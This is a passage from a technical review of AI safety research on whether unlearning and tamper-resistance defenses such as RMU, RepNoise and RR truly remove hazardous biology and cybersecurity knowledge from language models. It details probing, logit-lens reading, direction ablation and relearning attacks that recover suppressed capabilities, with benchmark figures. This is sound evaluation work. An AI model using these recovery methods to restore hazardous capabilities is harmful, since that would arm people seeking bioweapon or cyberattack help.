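Suppose a model's activation is (1, 2) for a question whose answer is yes, and (−1, 2) for a question whose answer is no. A decoder that reads the first number gets the answer. Rotating both activations by 90 degrees, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), gives (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Each rotated activation is perpendicular to its original, so their cosine similarity is zero.

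The old decoder now reads −2 in both cases and can't tell yes from no. But a new decoder that reads the second number gets 1 and −1, so it recovers the answers perfectly. The same works in thousands of dimensions. If *R* is the rotation and **w** the old decoder, then *R***w** reads the rotated activation exactly as **w** read the original:

$$(R\mathbf{w})^{\top}(R h) = \mathbf{w}^{\top} h .$$

A freshly trained probe could recover this information, but the logit lens would miss it because it uses the model's output layer, which was fitted to the original representations. The model's later layers were fitted to them too. In Zou and colleagues' Llama-3 model, RR trained no corrections above the 20th layer, so a rotation below that point could make the output useless without destroying any information. RR probably learns something messier than a single rotation, but a rotation would satisfy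 its loss, so low cosine similarities can't show that information is gone.

### Probing in the original RMU and RepNoise papers

Li and colleagues tested whether their RMU models still contained information that didn't appear in their answers. They trained a four-way linear probe on every layer, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes' accuracy was only slightly above chance in both subjects and at each model size they tested. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

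Later in the same paper, they wrote more cautiously that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. The recovery experiments on RMU support this reading. The probe result is sound, but it shows only that a linear decoder can't extract the answers from the activations, and the unchanged weights might still compute them if they received normal input.

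To study RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average activation at each layer to predict whether the input was harmful. In all the models they compared, the probes did best in the middle layers and very poorly in the early ones. Harmful fine-tuning did not increase the information about harmfulness, so they inferred that an attack uses information the model already has. They also reported that harmful fine-tuning did not restore the information RepNoise had removed.

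This probe measures whether a model can distinguish harmful from harmless text, but a model could lose that ability and still be able to write harmful text. It could also keep that ability after becoming unable to write harmful text. If RepNoise worked perfectly, all harmful texts would produce the same noise distribution, so no probe could tell one harmful text from another. A probe might still easily separate harmful from harmless text, because only the harmful text would look like noise. A better test would have the probe predict the content of harmful answers, such as which of several procedures a text describes.

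Rosati and colleagues also measured the probability each layer assigns to harmful and harmless sequences of tokens. RepNoise lowered the probability of the harmful tokens by a similar amount at almost every layer, which they took as evidence of "comprehensive and deep information removal". But RepNoise applies its ascent term at every layer, and that term directly lowers the probability of harmful text. The measurement therefore confirms that training met this objective throughout the network. A model that suppressed harmful tokens at every layer would produce the same result.

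*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that freezing the lower layers almost eliminated RepNoise's protection, while freezing the upper layers made almost no difference. The defense therefore depends on changes early in the network and can't act only near the output. However, an early disturbance like RMU's would also depend on the lower layers.

### The lens on four versions of Zephyr-7B

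In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to the original Zephyr-7B and three modified versions. The first was the released RMU model. They trained the second with NPO plus a term that preserves other behavior. As a baseline for ordinary safety training, they trained the third with DPO (direct preference optimization) to prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous topics.

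They read the residual stream after each of the model's 32 layers and took the most probable of the four letters as the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for the best layer, for the ordinary output, and after projecting out a separate direction at each layer.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, ordinary output | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Biology, logit lens | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
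| Biology, directions projected out | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Cybersecurity, ordinary output | 42.6 | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Cybersecurity, logit lens | 42.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |

On biology, the lens recovered about 6% of the accuracy gap for RMU, 26% for NPO and 56% for DPO. By the lens alone, RMU appears to have removed the most knowledge and DPO, the ordinary safety training, the least. But projecting out directions recovered the most for RMU, restoring its whole gap, compared with 62% for DPO and 45% for NPO.

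The order of events inside the model probably explains this. In the original Zephyr, the lens can decode correct answers at layer 19. RMU disrupts activations much earlier, at layers 5 to 7. The later layers keep their original weights but probably never compute the answer, so the lens has nothing to decode. DPO trains only on the output, so the model may still compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it afterward, which would leave a trace that the lens could detect.

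Some of the figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives 56% for the lens on DPO, while its table gives 48.2%. With the model's chat formatting, the figure was 50.7% for DPO, 34.7% for NPO and 31.7% for RMU, no higher than RMU's ordinary accuracy. NPO's best lens result on cybersecurity was also lower than its ordinary accuracy. With identical prompts, the best lens result should be at least as high as ordinary accuracy, because the lens at the last layer is the same as the ordinary output. Łucki and colleagues added an instruction to the lens prompts to answer with a letter, which may explain the discrepancy. These uncertainties don't affect the contrast between RMU and DPO.

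Lynch and colleagues used probes to extract knowledge from original and unlearned models at comparable rates, according to Łucki and colleagues' review of earlier work. Probes can therefore detect suppressed knowledge when the model still computes it.

### The same weights, readable with one prompt and not another

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on Zephyr-7B. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions, and compared the original model with its unlearned versions. As in the original RMU paper, the probes recovered no meaningful information after RMU.

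They also probed a version of Zephyr unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Putting unrelated Hindi text before the questions raised that model's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr on ordinary questions. It also raised the probes' accuracy. The weights were the same with and without the Hindi text, so the prompt determined whether the model computed anything a probe could read.

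This makes it risky to infer removal from a probe that fails on one style of prompt. ELM would have looked much more thorough than it is if Jang and colleagues had tested it only on the standard questions. They describe RMU's removal as robust because neither rephrased prompts nor probes recovered much. But Łucki and colleagues had already recovered most of the missing accuracy from the Zephyr model trained with RMU by disguising the words that trigger its noise. Hindi filler leaves those words in place, so it doesn't test for that weakness.

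### Traces in the weights

The idea behind the logit lens also applies to weights. Each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed vector to the residual stream when it fires. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens all concern influenza, for example, the vector probably helps the model write about influenza. Researchers have used this method to find "concept vectors" for hundreds of common concepts. They can then check whether unlearning changed the vectors or only the model's answers.

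This check doesn't depend on a prompt, so a defense can't defeat it by corrupting the activations. RMU training left every concept vector outside layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr unchanged, so part of the result for RMU is known in advance.

Łucki and colleagues suggest that locating and modifying such vectors may be a better approach to unlearning than adding noise. But a vector that promotes the names of viruses may not contain any particular fact about them. The model may also spread a fact over many vectors, none of which gives a recognizable list of tokens. An intact concept vector shows that part of the mechanism remains, but recovering the knowledge takes a further experiment.

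### Measuring the shape of the change

Probes and lenses test for particular answers. A broader approach compares the overall arrangement of a model's activations before and after unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used several such measures to study when forgetting can be reversed:

- PCA similarity compares the main directions along which activations vary. PCA (principal component analysis) finds these directions.
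- PCA shift measures how far the activations have moved as a group. A related summary, the mean PCA distance, combines the drift into one number.
- CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures whether two models arrange the same set of texts in the same pattern.
- Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights.

In its simplest form, CKA starts from two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, with one row per text. Subtracting the average row from each table centers them, and then

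$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F} .$$

The subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two patterns match exactly. Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, so it would be 1 in the example where every cosine similarity was zero. Adding a constant vector to every activation doesn't change it either, because centering subtracts that vector. CKA can therefore show that the information is intact when the model's output has collapsed.

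Xu and colleagues sort forgetting along two lines. It is catastrophic if the model also loses abilities it was supposed to keep. It is reversible if brief further training brings performance on the forget set back almost to its original level. For a performance measure *E*, they define the remaining loss as

$$\Delta_r = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_r),$$

where θ₀ are the original weights and θᵣ the weights after unlearning and retraining. Forgetting is reversible when Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, and they found this very hard to achieve.

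Xu and colleagues tested six main unlearning methods on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems. The original Yi-6B scored 78.9% accuracy on the forget set of abstracts and code. One version of gradient ascent, which trains a model to be worse at predicting the forget set, lowered this to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining brought it back to about 77%. They report that the internal representations had stayed largely intact.

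Repeated unlearning did more damage. With moderate settings, gradient ascent and training on random labels made performance collapse on both the forget and retain sets, but retraining restored it. Under other settings the collapse was permanent. Even when retraining could reverse the collapse, adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt recovered nothing, so their failure is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Xu and colleagues also found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, with little collateral damage.

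Comparing representations as well as measuring accuracy is useful because a small change near the output can make a model fail while leaving its earlier activations almost untouched. But the retraining evidence doesn't fully justify the word "reversible". After a single unlearning request, Xu and colleagues retrained on the entire forget set and then measured accuracy on that same set, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

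The geometric measures can also mislead. CKA depends mostly on large differences between texts, such as topic and style. A high CKA shows that most of the structure is intact, but a defense could delete a few hundred facts and still leave CKA close to 1, because those facts make up a tiny part of that structure.

### Knowing a fact and being able to say it

Fictitious facts make a cleaner experiment, because the model can't have learned them earlier. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* uses TOFU, a collection of English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which the researchers translated into four more languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these facts and then made it unlearn those about 1% of the authors, mainly with DPO. Its score on English questions about those authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. The researchers could then compare three models: the fine-tuned model,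 the unlearned model, and the base model, which was never trained on the facts.

The activations of the fine-tuned and unlearned models stayed closely aligned through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This fits the DPO result with the logit lens, since a model that changes only in its later layers could still retrieve the answer in its middle layers. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because cosine similarity is high even between unrelated questions in these models, and the paper cautions that similar activations don't guarantee that the model is retrieving the same fact.

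A PCA plot showed that the unlearned model's activations did not return to those of the base model. Ideally, successful unlearning would make the two match, so the paper interprets the difference as a sign that unlearning reorganized or suppressed the knowledge. However, the base model is an imperfect reference because it was never trained on the other 99% of the authors, whom the unlearned model was supposed to remember. Even perfect deletion would therefore leave the two models different. A model fine-tuned only on the retained authors would be a fairer comparison.

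The paper's steering experiment is stronger evidence. It recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The steering direction came from a model that had unlearned other authors, so it could not have supplied the answers.

The same paper shows a large gap between retrieving facts and expressing them, even without unlearning. After fine-tuning on the English facts, Qwen scored only 11 when both the questions and the expected answers were in German. Its score rose by 61 points when the researchers kept the German questions but asked for answers in English. The model could process the questions and retrieve the facts but could not express them in German.

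*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports a similar split after a direct edit to the activations. Suppressing one sparse autoencoder feature specific to French in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but it could still understand the language, and its general reasoning on MMLU was unaffected. A test that only asked it to write in French would have suggested the model had lost the language.

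Sparse autoencoders can also miss information in the other direction. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains, the features never add up to exactly the original activation, and no edit to the features can reach the remainder. If **ĥ** is the reconstruction, the share captured is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert} .$$

At a value of 0.8, the missing part is a fifth as long as the activation and could easily encode a one-word answer. So a search that finds no active feature for hazardous biology does not show that the information is absent.

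### From reading to recovery

A probe's success can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned the subject from its own training data, though the controls can largely rule this out. It may also read information that the model never uses, as in the rotation example, where the answer is perfectly readable but the later layers can't use it. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

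Information that the later layers never use still matters for security, because someone with the weights can attach the probe to the model and read the answers directly. Readable answers on held-out facts are therefore good evidence that a defense has not removed the knowledge. How useful they are to an attacker depends on what the probe can read. Most of these probes choose among four letters, and *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that correct letters often come with incoherent explanations.

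A failed probe is much harder to interpret. The probe may be too simple for the way the information is encoded, or the prompt may have triggered the defense before the model could compute the answer. With RMU, the second problem seems to have misled careful researchers using well-designed tests, and a stronger probe would not have helped them.

A better test would project out the direction that a defense adds, then retrain the probe and compare its accuracy layer by layer. If the answer reappears at about the layer where the original model computes it, the defense was blocking a computation that still works. If the activations look normal again but the answer is still missing, erasure becomes more likely, though further training might still bring the answer back.

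## How fast capabilities return under further training

Probes and lenses read activations, so they miss knowledge that the weights store but the model never uses. Further training changes the weights directly. If a defense has only blocked some knowledge, a little training may unblock it, but if the knowledge is gone, the model has to relearn it from data that contains it. How quickly the knowledge returns is therefore evidence about whether the defense removed it.

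Relearning speed alone is hard to interpret. Suppose a defended model regains its accuracy on hazardous questions after 200 training steps on hazardous papers. The training may have restored access to knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the model that knowledge again. Xu and colleagues' retraining results had this problem because they trained on the same forget set they later tested. Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because a defense could slow harmful fine-tuning, as RepNoise aims to do, while leaving the knowledge in place.

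To test whether further training recovers forgotten facts or teaches them again, researchers can choose training data that can't teach the tested facts. They can use text on an unrelated subject, or they can train on some of the forgotten facts and test others that can't be inferred from them. If the model recovers the tested facts, its weights must have held them all along.

### Deeb and Roger's split test

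Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of weights. Let θ be the original weights, *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, and *Y* the answer to a question. Unlearning has fully removed the answer when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0 ,$$

which means that knowing the unlearned weights gives no help in guessing the answer. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true date had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead, unlearning should still lead to weights that don't differ in any predictable way. Rosati and colleagues' definition applies the same quantity to activations instead of weights.

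No one can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack that they call retraining on T:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that share little information, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold the facts, but it can't teach the facts in V. The test depends on keeping the two groups independent, and Deeb and Roger built four datasets with this in mind:

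- Years asks for the dates of major 20th-century events.
- MMLU, the general knowledge test, provides ten groups of subjects with little overlap. Four served as T, one as V, and the other five as retain data.
- WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

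WMDP needed heavy filtering because some of its questions overlap. For example, two are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining on T would teach the model the answer to the question in V. Filtering cut the dataset from 3,260 questions to 785, though Deeb and Roger say that most of the excluded questions were probably harmless to keep.

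They ran most of the experiments on Llama-3-8B with RMU, GradDiff and a method that trains the model on random incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

RMU and GradDiff considerably lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three methods on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's developers released.

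On the Years data, Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, but retraining still brought many of the dates back. RMU's failure to remove those dates was therefore not due to the need to preserve other abilities.

### What the 88% figure means

Later papers often cite one number from this work. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, for instance, write that unlearning methods show recovery rates above 88%. It is easy to read this as 88% of the lost accuracy, but Deeb and Roger define the rate as

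$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T} .$$

The recovery rate differs from the gap recovered, which subtracts the defended model's accuracy from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. An unlearned model that guesses at random among four options would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36% (25/70). A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 61.6%, which is about 81% of the original model's accuracy when both are measured from chance ((61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25)).

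The figure somewhat overstates recovery, but the conclusion still holds after correction. The figure covers only knowledge from pretraining and only unlearning that largely preserved other abilities. With 157 questions in each V and two runs, sampling error alone could change an accuracy by up to about 5.5 percentage points.

Retraining on T gives a model practice with the question format, which could raise its score on V without restoring any knowledge. The denominator accounts for this because the original model gets the same training.

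### The exception for invented birthdays

Results differed on Random Birthdays. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for GradDiff and training on incorrect answers were below 35%. Accuracy for those two methods was therefore also below 35%, since no model can score above 100%.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above chance. The two methods therefore left little or nothing for this attack to recover, and their results are close to what removal would produce.

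Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to erase. Tests on invented facts, such as the fictitious authors in TOFU, have a cleaner baseline, but if this suspicion is right, they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on real hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger leave the question open because they have only one dataset of invented facts.

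An early mistake in this dataset shows how much the independence of the facts matters. The first version gave a few names more than one birthday, and retraining on T appeared to recover the unlearned information. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of that recovery disappeared for GradDiff and for training on incorrect answers.

They also tested whether the attack can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran GradDiff on only the second half. This left the weights that stored the birthdays unchanged, so unlearning could only hide the birthdays. They had the model keep some birthdays and suppress others. Accuracy on the suppressed ones fell to 35%, and retraining on T quickly raised it to 83%.

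This makes the attack more credible, but the attack can still miss hidden knowledge. If a defense blocked each fact in a separate part of the model, unblocking the facts in T might not unblock those in V. The test also suits facts better than skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code into two groups that share little information.

### The same test on a loss like RR's

Xiao and colleagues repeated the split test on Llama-3.1-8B. One of their methods, MLP Breaking, trains the outputs of a model's MLPs to be perpendicular to their original values on forget-set text. Its loss is

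$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\langle h',\, h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right),$$

where *h* is the original MLP output and *h′* the new one. Like RR's forget term, it falls to zero at a right angle.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking lowered the score to 27.3%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 55.8%, recovering 94% of the loss. After RMU, retraining raised the score from 28.7% to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss. On biology questions, where the original model scored 64.0%, retraining after RMU raised the score from 26.7% to 49.8%, recovering only 62% of the loss.

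The lower biology figure may partly reflect general damage, since RMU had cut that model's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 45.5%. These shares also use the original model's accuracy without retraining as their baseline, so they aren't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's rates. On the cybersecurity questions, aiming the loss at minor components of the activations made little difference alone, but combining it with a second technique limited accuracy after retraining to 43.3% for RMU and 31.6% for MLP Breaking.

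The MLP Breaking result is relevant to RR because it shows that making activations perpendicular to their old values does not necessarily destroy the underlying knowledge. The evidence is indirect, because RR applies its loss to the residual stream instead of MLP outputs and targets harmful answers rather than a body of facts.

### Training on text that has nothing to do with the facts

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B on ten harmless biology samples from WMDP's retain set. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

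| Method | Before training | After 10 retain-set samples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

MMLU accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully. The retain set covers the same broad field as the questions, but a model can't learn the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology from ten harmless texts.

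Training on five hazardous samples from the forget set raised the RMU model to 62.4%, only slightly above the result with harmless text. If the model had needed to relearn the facts, the content of the training text should have mattered a great deal.

RMU was the easiest of the three to reverse, although it had looked the most thorough under the logit lens. Both results are consistent with RMU introducing a disturbance at three early layers, because a small change that switches it off would let the later layers work again.

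A 2026 study fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and measured each version's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after. The original model scored 73.2%.

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Gap recovered | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
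| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

RMU's result is the clearest. Training on arithmetic problems, which contain no virology, raised the model's virology score by 41 points. Its general accuracy fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the gain. Projecting out a single direction had recovered only 57% of the gap in the same model. Training on arithmetic brought back most of the remaining 43%, so that knowledge had not been erased either.

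ILU-RMU adds a term meant to help RMU survive later fine-tuning, and less of the lost capability returned (61%). The added term might have removed some knowledge or only made the block harder to undo. A single training run on one unrelated dataset isn't enough to tell which.

After training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, the GradDiff model's biology accuracy more than doubled, but its MMLU accuracy rose just as much, from chance to 54.7%. Unlearning had broken the model's general abilities, and the mathematics training seems to have repaired them. A repaired model can answer some hazardous questions by using ordinary biology and ruling out poor options, so the biology gain doesn't measure how many hazardous facts survived. The MMLU gain does show that the model still held a good deal of knowledge that looked lost, because GSM8K could not have taught it the other subjects in MMLU.

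These accuracies, like those for directional ablation, come from a forced choice among four letters. In a smaller check of written answers after the mathematics training, the researcher again found correct letters with incoherent or contradictory explanations. NPO-ILU still produced incoherent text, so its higher score isn't evidence of a usable ability.

### RepNoise's record

RepNoise has to meet a different standard because it is designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues presented it as the first defense to do this for text generation. Their claim covers attacks that use the same kind of harmful data as the defense. In their own tests, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

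Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran that evaluation with the same released model, code, data, training settings and harmfulness classifier. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. The original code had turned shuffling off, so every repetition of an attack was identical. They ran the attack five times with different random orders and found that shuffling alone could make the defense fail.

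They found the same weakness in Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps. Across the two defenses, results also changed drastically when they used a different implementation of the training software, slightly different training settings, or a slightly different prompt format in the test.

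An attacker can try several random orders and keep the best result, so the average outcome overstates a defense's security. Qi and colleagues compare a durability claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or more time. They recommend that developers limit their claims about models similarly.

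Deeb and Roger's split test more directly tests whether RepNoise removed anything. They divided the data used for the defense into subsets with little shared information, retrained the released model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. After a wide search over training settings, they matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. The search matters because RepNoise works against some training settings and not others, so a researcher who tried only a few might mistake an obstacle to training for missing knowledge.

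RepNoise's protection also appears to depend on the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, reports how often harmful requests succeeded before and after harmful fine-tuning. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RepNoise, the rate rose from 4% to 53% on one benchmark and from 7% to 38% on another. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose only from 1% to 8%. Developers of a rival method have little reason to tune RepNoise carefully, so the Qwen figures may somewhat understate its protection.

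*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) still counts RepNoise and TAR as the only published methods with public models that offer some resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It adds that harmful fine-tuning can defeat newer methods, as their own papers show.

### When the attacker keeps training

An attacker who fails after one round of fine-tuning can continue training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses against harmful fine-tuning on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three epochs and evaluated it at 21 points during training. They repeated this at three learning rates and trained the undefended models in the same way at each rate.

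Further training made the model more harmful in all 72 defended runs. A judge scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request, and the average score rose by 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defenses added little to the time an attacker needs.

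In one combination, the VAA defense kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout further training, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general questions against 0.664 for the undefended model. In other runs, harmfulness rose while general ability fell. With the CTRAP defense, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and its capability fell from 0.57 to 0.50. In such cases, an attacker who wants competent help has gained less than the harmfulness score suggests.

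Zloczower and colleagues group defenses by the kind of attacker each is designed to resist, such as one who makes only small changes or trains only briefly. They place RepNoise among the methods meant to remove harmful information, but they tested none from that group, and their survey doesn't include RR. They used one random seed per run, so the small differences between defenses are unreliable, but a rise in all 72 runs is hard to attribute to chance.

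A shorter attack on a smaller model gave similar results. *INSEP* (2026) compared several defenses on Llama-3.2-1B, including Booster, which Zloczower and colleagues also tested. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on the paper's measure of harm. Under the strongest attack that edits the weights to delete refusal, scores for the same defenses differed by as much as 0.83. A defense can therefore work well against targeted weight edits and still give almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning.

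These experiments are a good test of how durable a defense is, but a poor test of whether it removed the harmful computation. The attacker trains the model on harmful answers and the judge scores answers of the same kind, so the training may teach a new ability as well as unlock an old one. If a defended model catches up with the original as quickly as these did, the defense probably removed little. If it recovers slowly, the defense may have removed something or may only have made the model harder to train.

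### RR and the limits of a failed attack

Le and colleagues found that a model can resist fine-tuning while still retaining the capability. They applied RR to password-locked models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, and rerouted the activations on prompts without it. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the accuracy gap, but with the password, the same models scored within four percentage points of the original model's best accuracy.

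Nearly all of the ability was still there, although the fine-tuning result alone could have suggested that RR had removed most of it. These were artificial models, and the password gave the ability a protected route that an ordinary RR model might not have. Still, the result shows that RR can block recovery by both training and directional ablation while the ability remains, so if both methods fail, that is only weak evidence that the ability is gone.

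It also limits what developers can learn from tests that tamper with weights. A successful attack sets a lower bound on what a model can still do. The best possible attack should also set an upper bound on what ordinary users could get from the model, because someone who can change the weights has more power than someone who can only write prompts. But developers can only run particular attacks, and these may miss abilities that a prompt can recover. On Le and colleagues' models, a prompt with the right password recovered far more than fine-tuning did.

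Using several kinds of attack makes an underestimate less likely. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper in which Che and colleagues tried a series of existing attacks on eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU. All eight were vulnerable, but to different degrees.

### What a fair comparison needs

Relearning speed means little without two other models that go through the same training. One is the original model, which shows how well a model does when nothing has been removed. The other is a model that never learned the material, which shows how much the training itself can teach. If *A* is each model's accuracy on held-out facts after the same training, the share of the original's advantage that the defended model has kept is

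$$\frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never learned}}} .$$

Suppose the original model reaches 70%, the model that never learned the facts 35%, and the defended model 63%. The defended model has kept 28 points of the original's 35-point advantage, or 80%. If the defense had removed the capability in the strongest sense, this share would stay near zero at every amount of training. A share that starts near zero and then climbs steeply would suggest that the defense blocks the capability in a way that takes some effort to undo.

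The original model has to go through the same training, because fine-tuning can raise its score by teaching it the test format or lower it by reducing its general ability, as happened to RMU's Llama-3 model on MMLU after the mathematics training. Reporting general accuracy alongside the result also exposes cases like GradDiff. Qi and colleagues' results on RepNoise show that each run also needs to be repeated with several random seeds and training settings.

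A model that never learned the material is the hardest part of the comparison to obtain. Deeb and Roger had one for their birthday data because they made up the birthdays. For hazardous biology, the nearest equivalent is a model trained from the start on filtered data, but most studies of RMU and RepNoise have compared the defended model only with the original.

Testing RR requires one more adjustment, because RR targets the writing of harmful answers rather than a list of facts. Researchers could fine-tune an RR model on harmful answers about fraud, then ask it about hacking and have experts grade its answers for correctness. The fraud data could teach the model to comply, but not how to break into a computer. If its hacking answers were as good as those of the original model after the same training, RR would have left that skill in place.

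## How far the weights move, and which changes reverse

Relearning tests are slow, and their results depend on the attacker's data and settings, so researchers have looked for properties of the weights that predict whether a defense will last. All three defenses adjust the weights of a trained model. If the adjustment is small, the harmful computation may still be there, and a small adjustment in the opposite direction may reactivate it.

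### Distance, rank and straight paths

The simplest measure is weight-space distance. Let θ₀ be the list of all the original model's weights and θᵤ the same list after the defense. The distance is the length of the difference:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2} .$$

How far the weights move depends heavily on the size of the model. Random noise with standard deviation *s*, added to each of *N* weights, moves a model by about *s*√*N*, so the same noise moves a model with ten billion weights 100 times as far as one with a million.

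The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a weight matrix. RR trains LoRA corrections, so each of its updates has the form Δ*W* = *BA*, where *A* has only *r* rows. If an input *x* is perpendicular to all of those rows, then Δ*Wx* = 0 and the matrix's output for *x* doesn't change. If the inputs have 4,096 components and *r* is 16, the update has no effect on a 4,080-dimensional space of inputs. An attacker could cancel the update by adding −*BA*, which has the same rank.

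RMU doesn't limit the rank of its weight update. Its code trains the MLP output matrices in three layers and can change every entry. But the forget term pushes all hazardous activations toward one vector, so a large part of the update may have rank one, adding only multiples of that vector to the output.

Linear mode connectivity concerns the models that lie between two others. Mixing the weights of the original and defended models gives

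$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u ,$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The two models are linearly connected if the loss at each point is no higher than the same mixture of the losses at the two ends. A rise above that level is a barrier. Researchers usually look for barriers on data that both models should handle well, because performance on the forget set is supposed to change.

### What researchers have measured

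In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. RMU moved the weights by 26.3 and lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on retain-set text then raised accuracy to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the drop.

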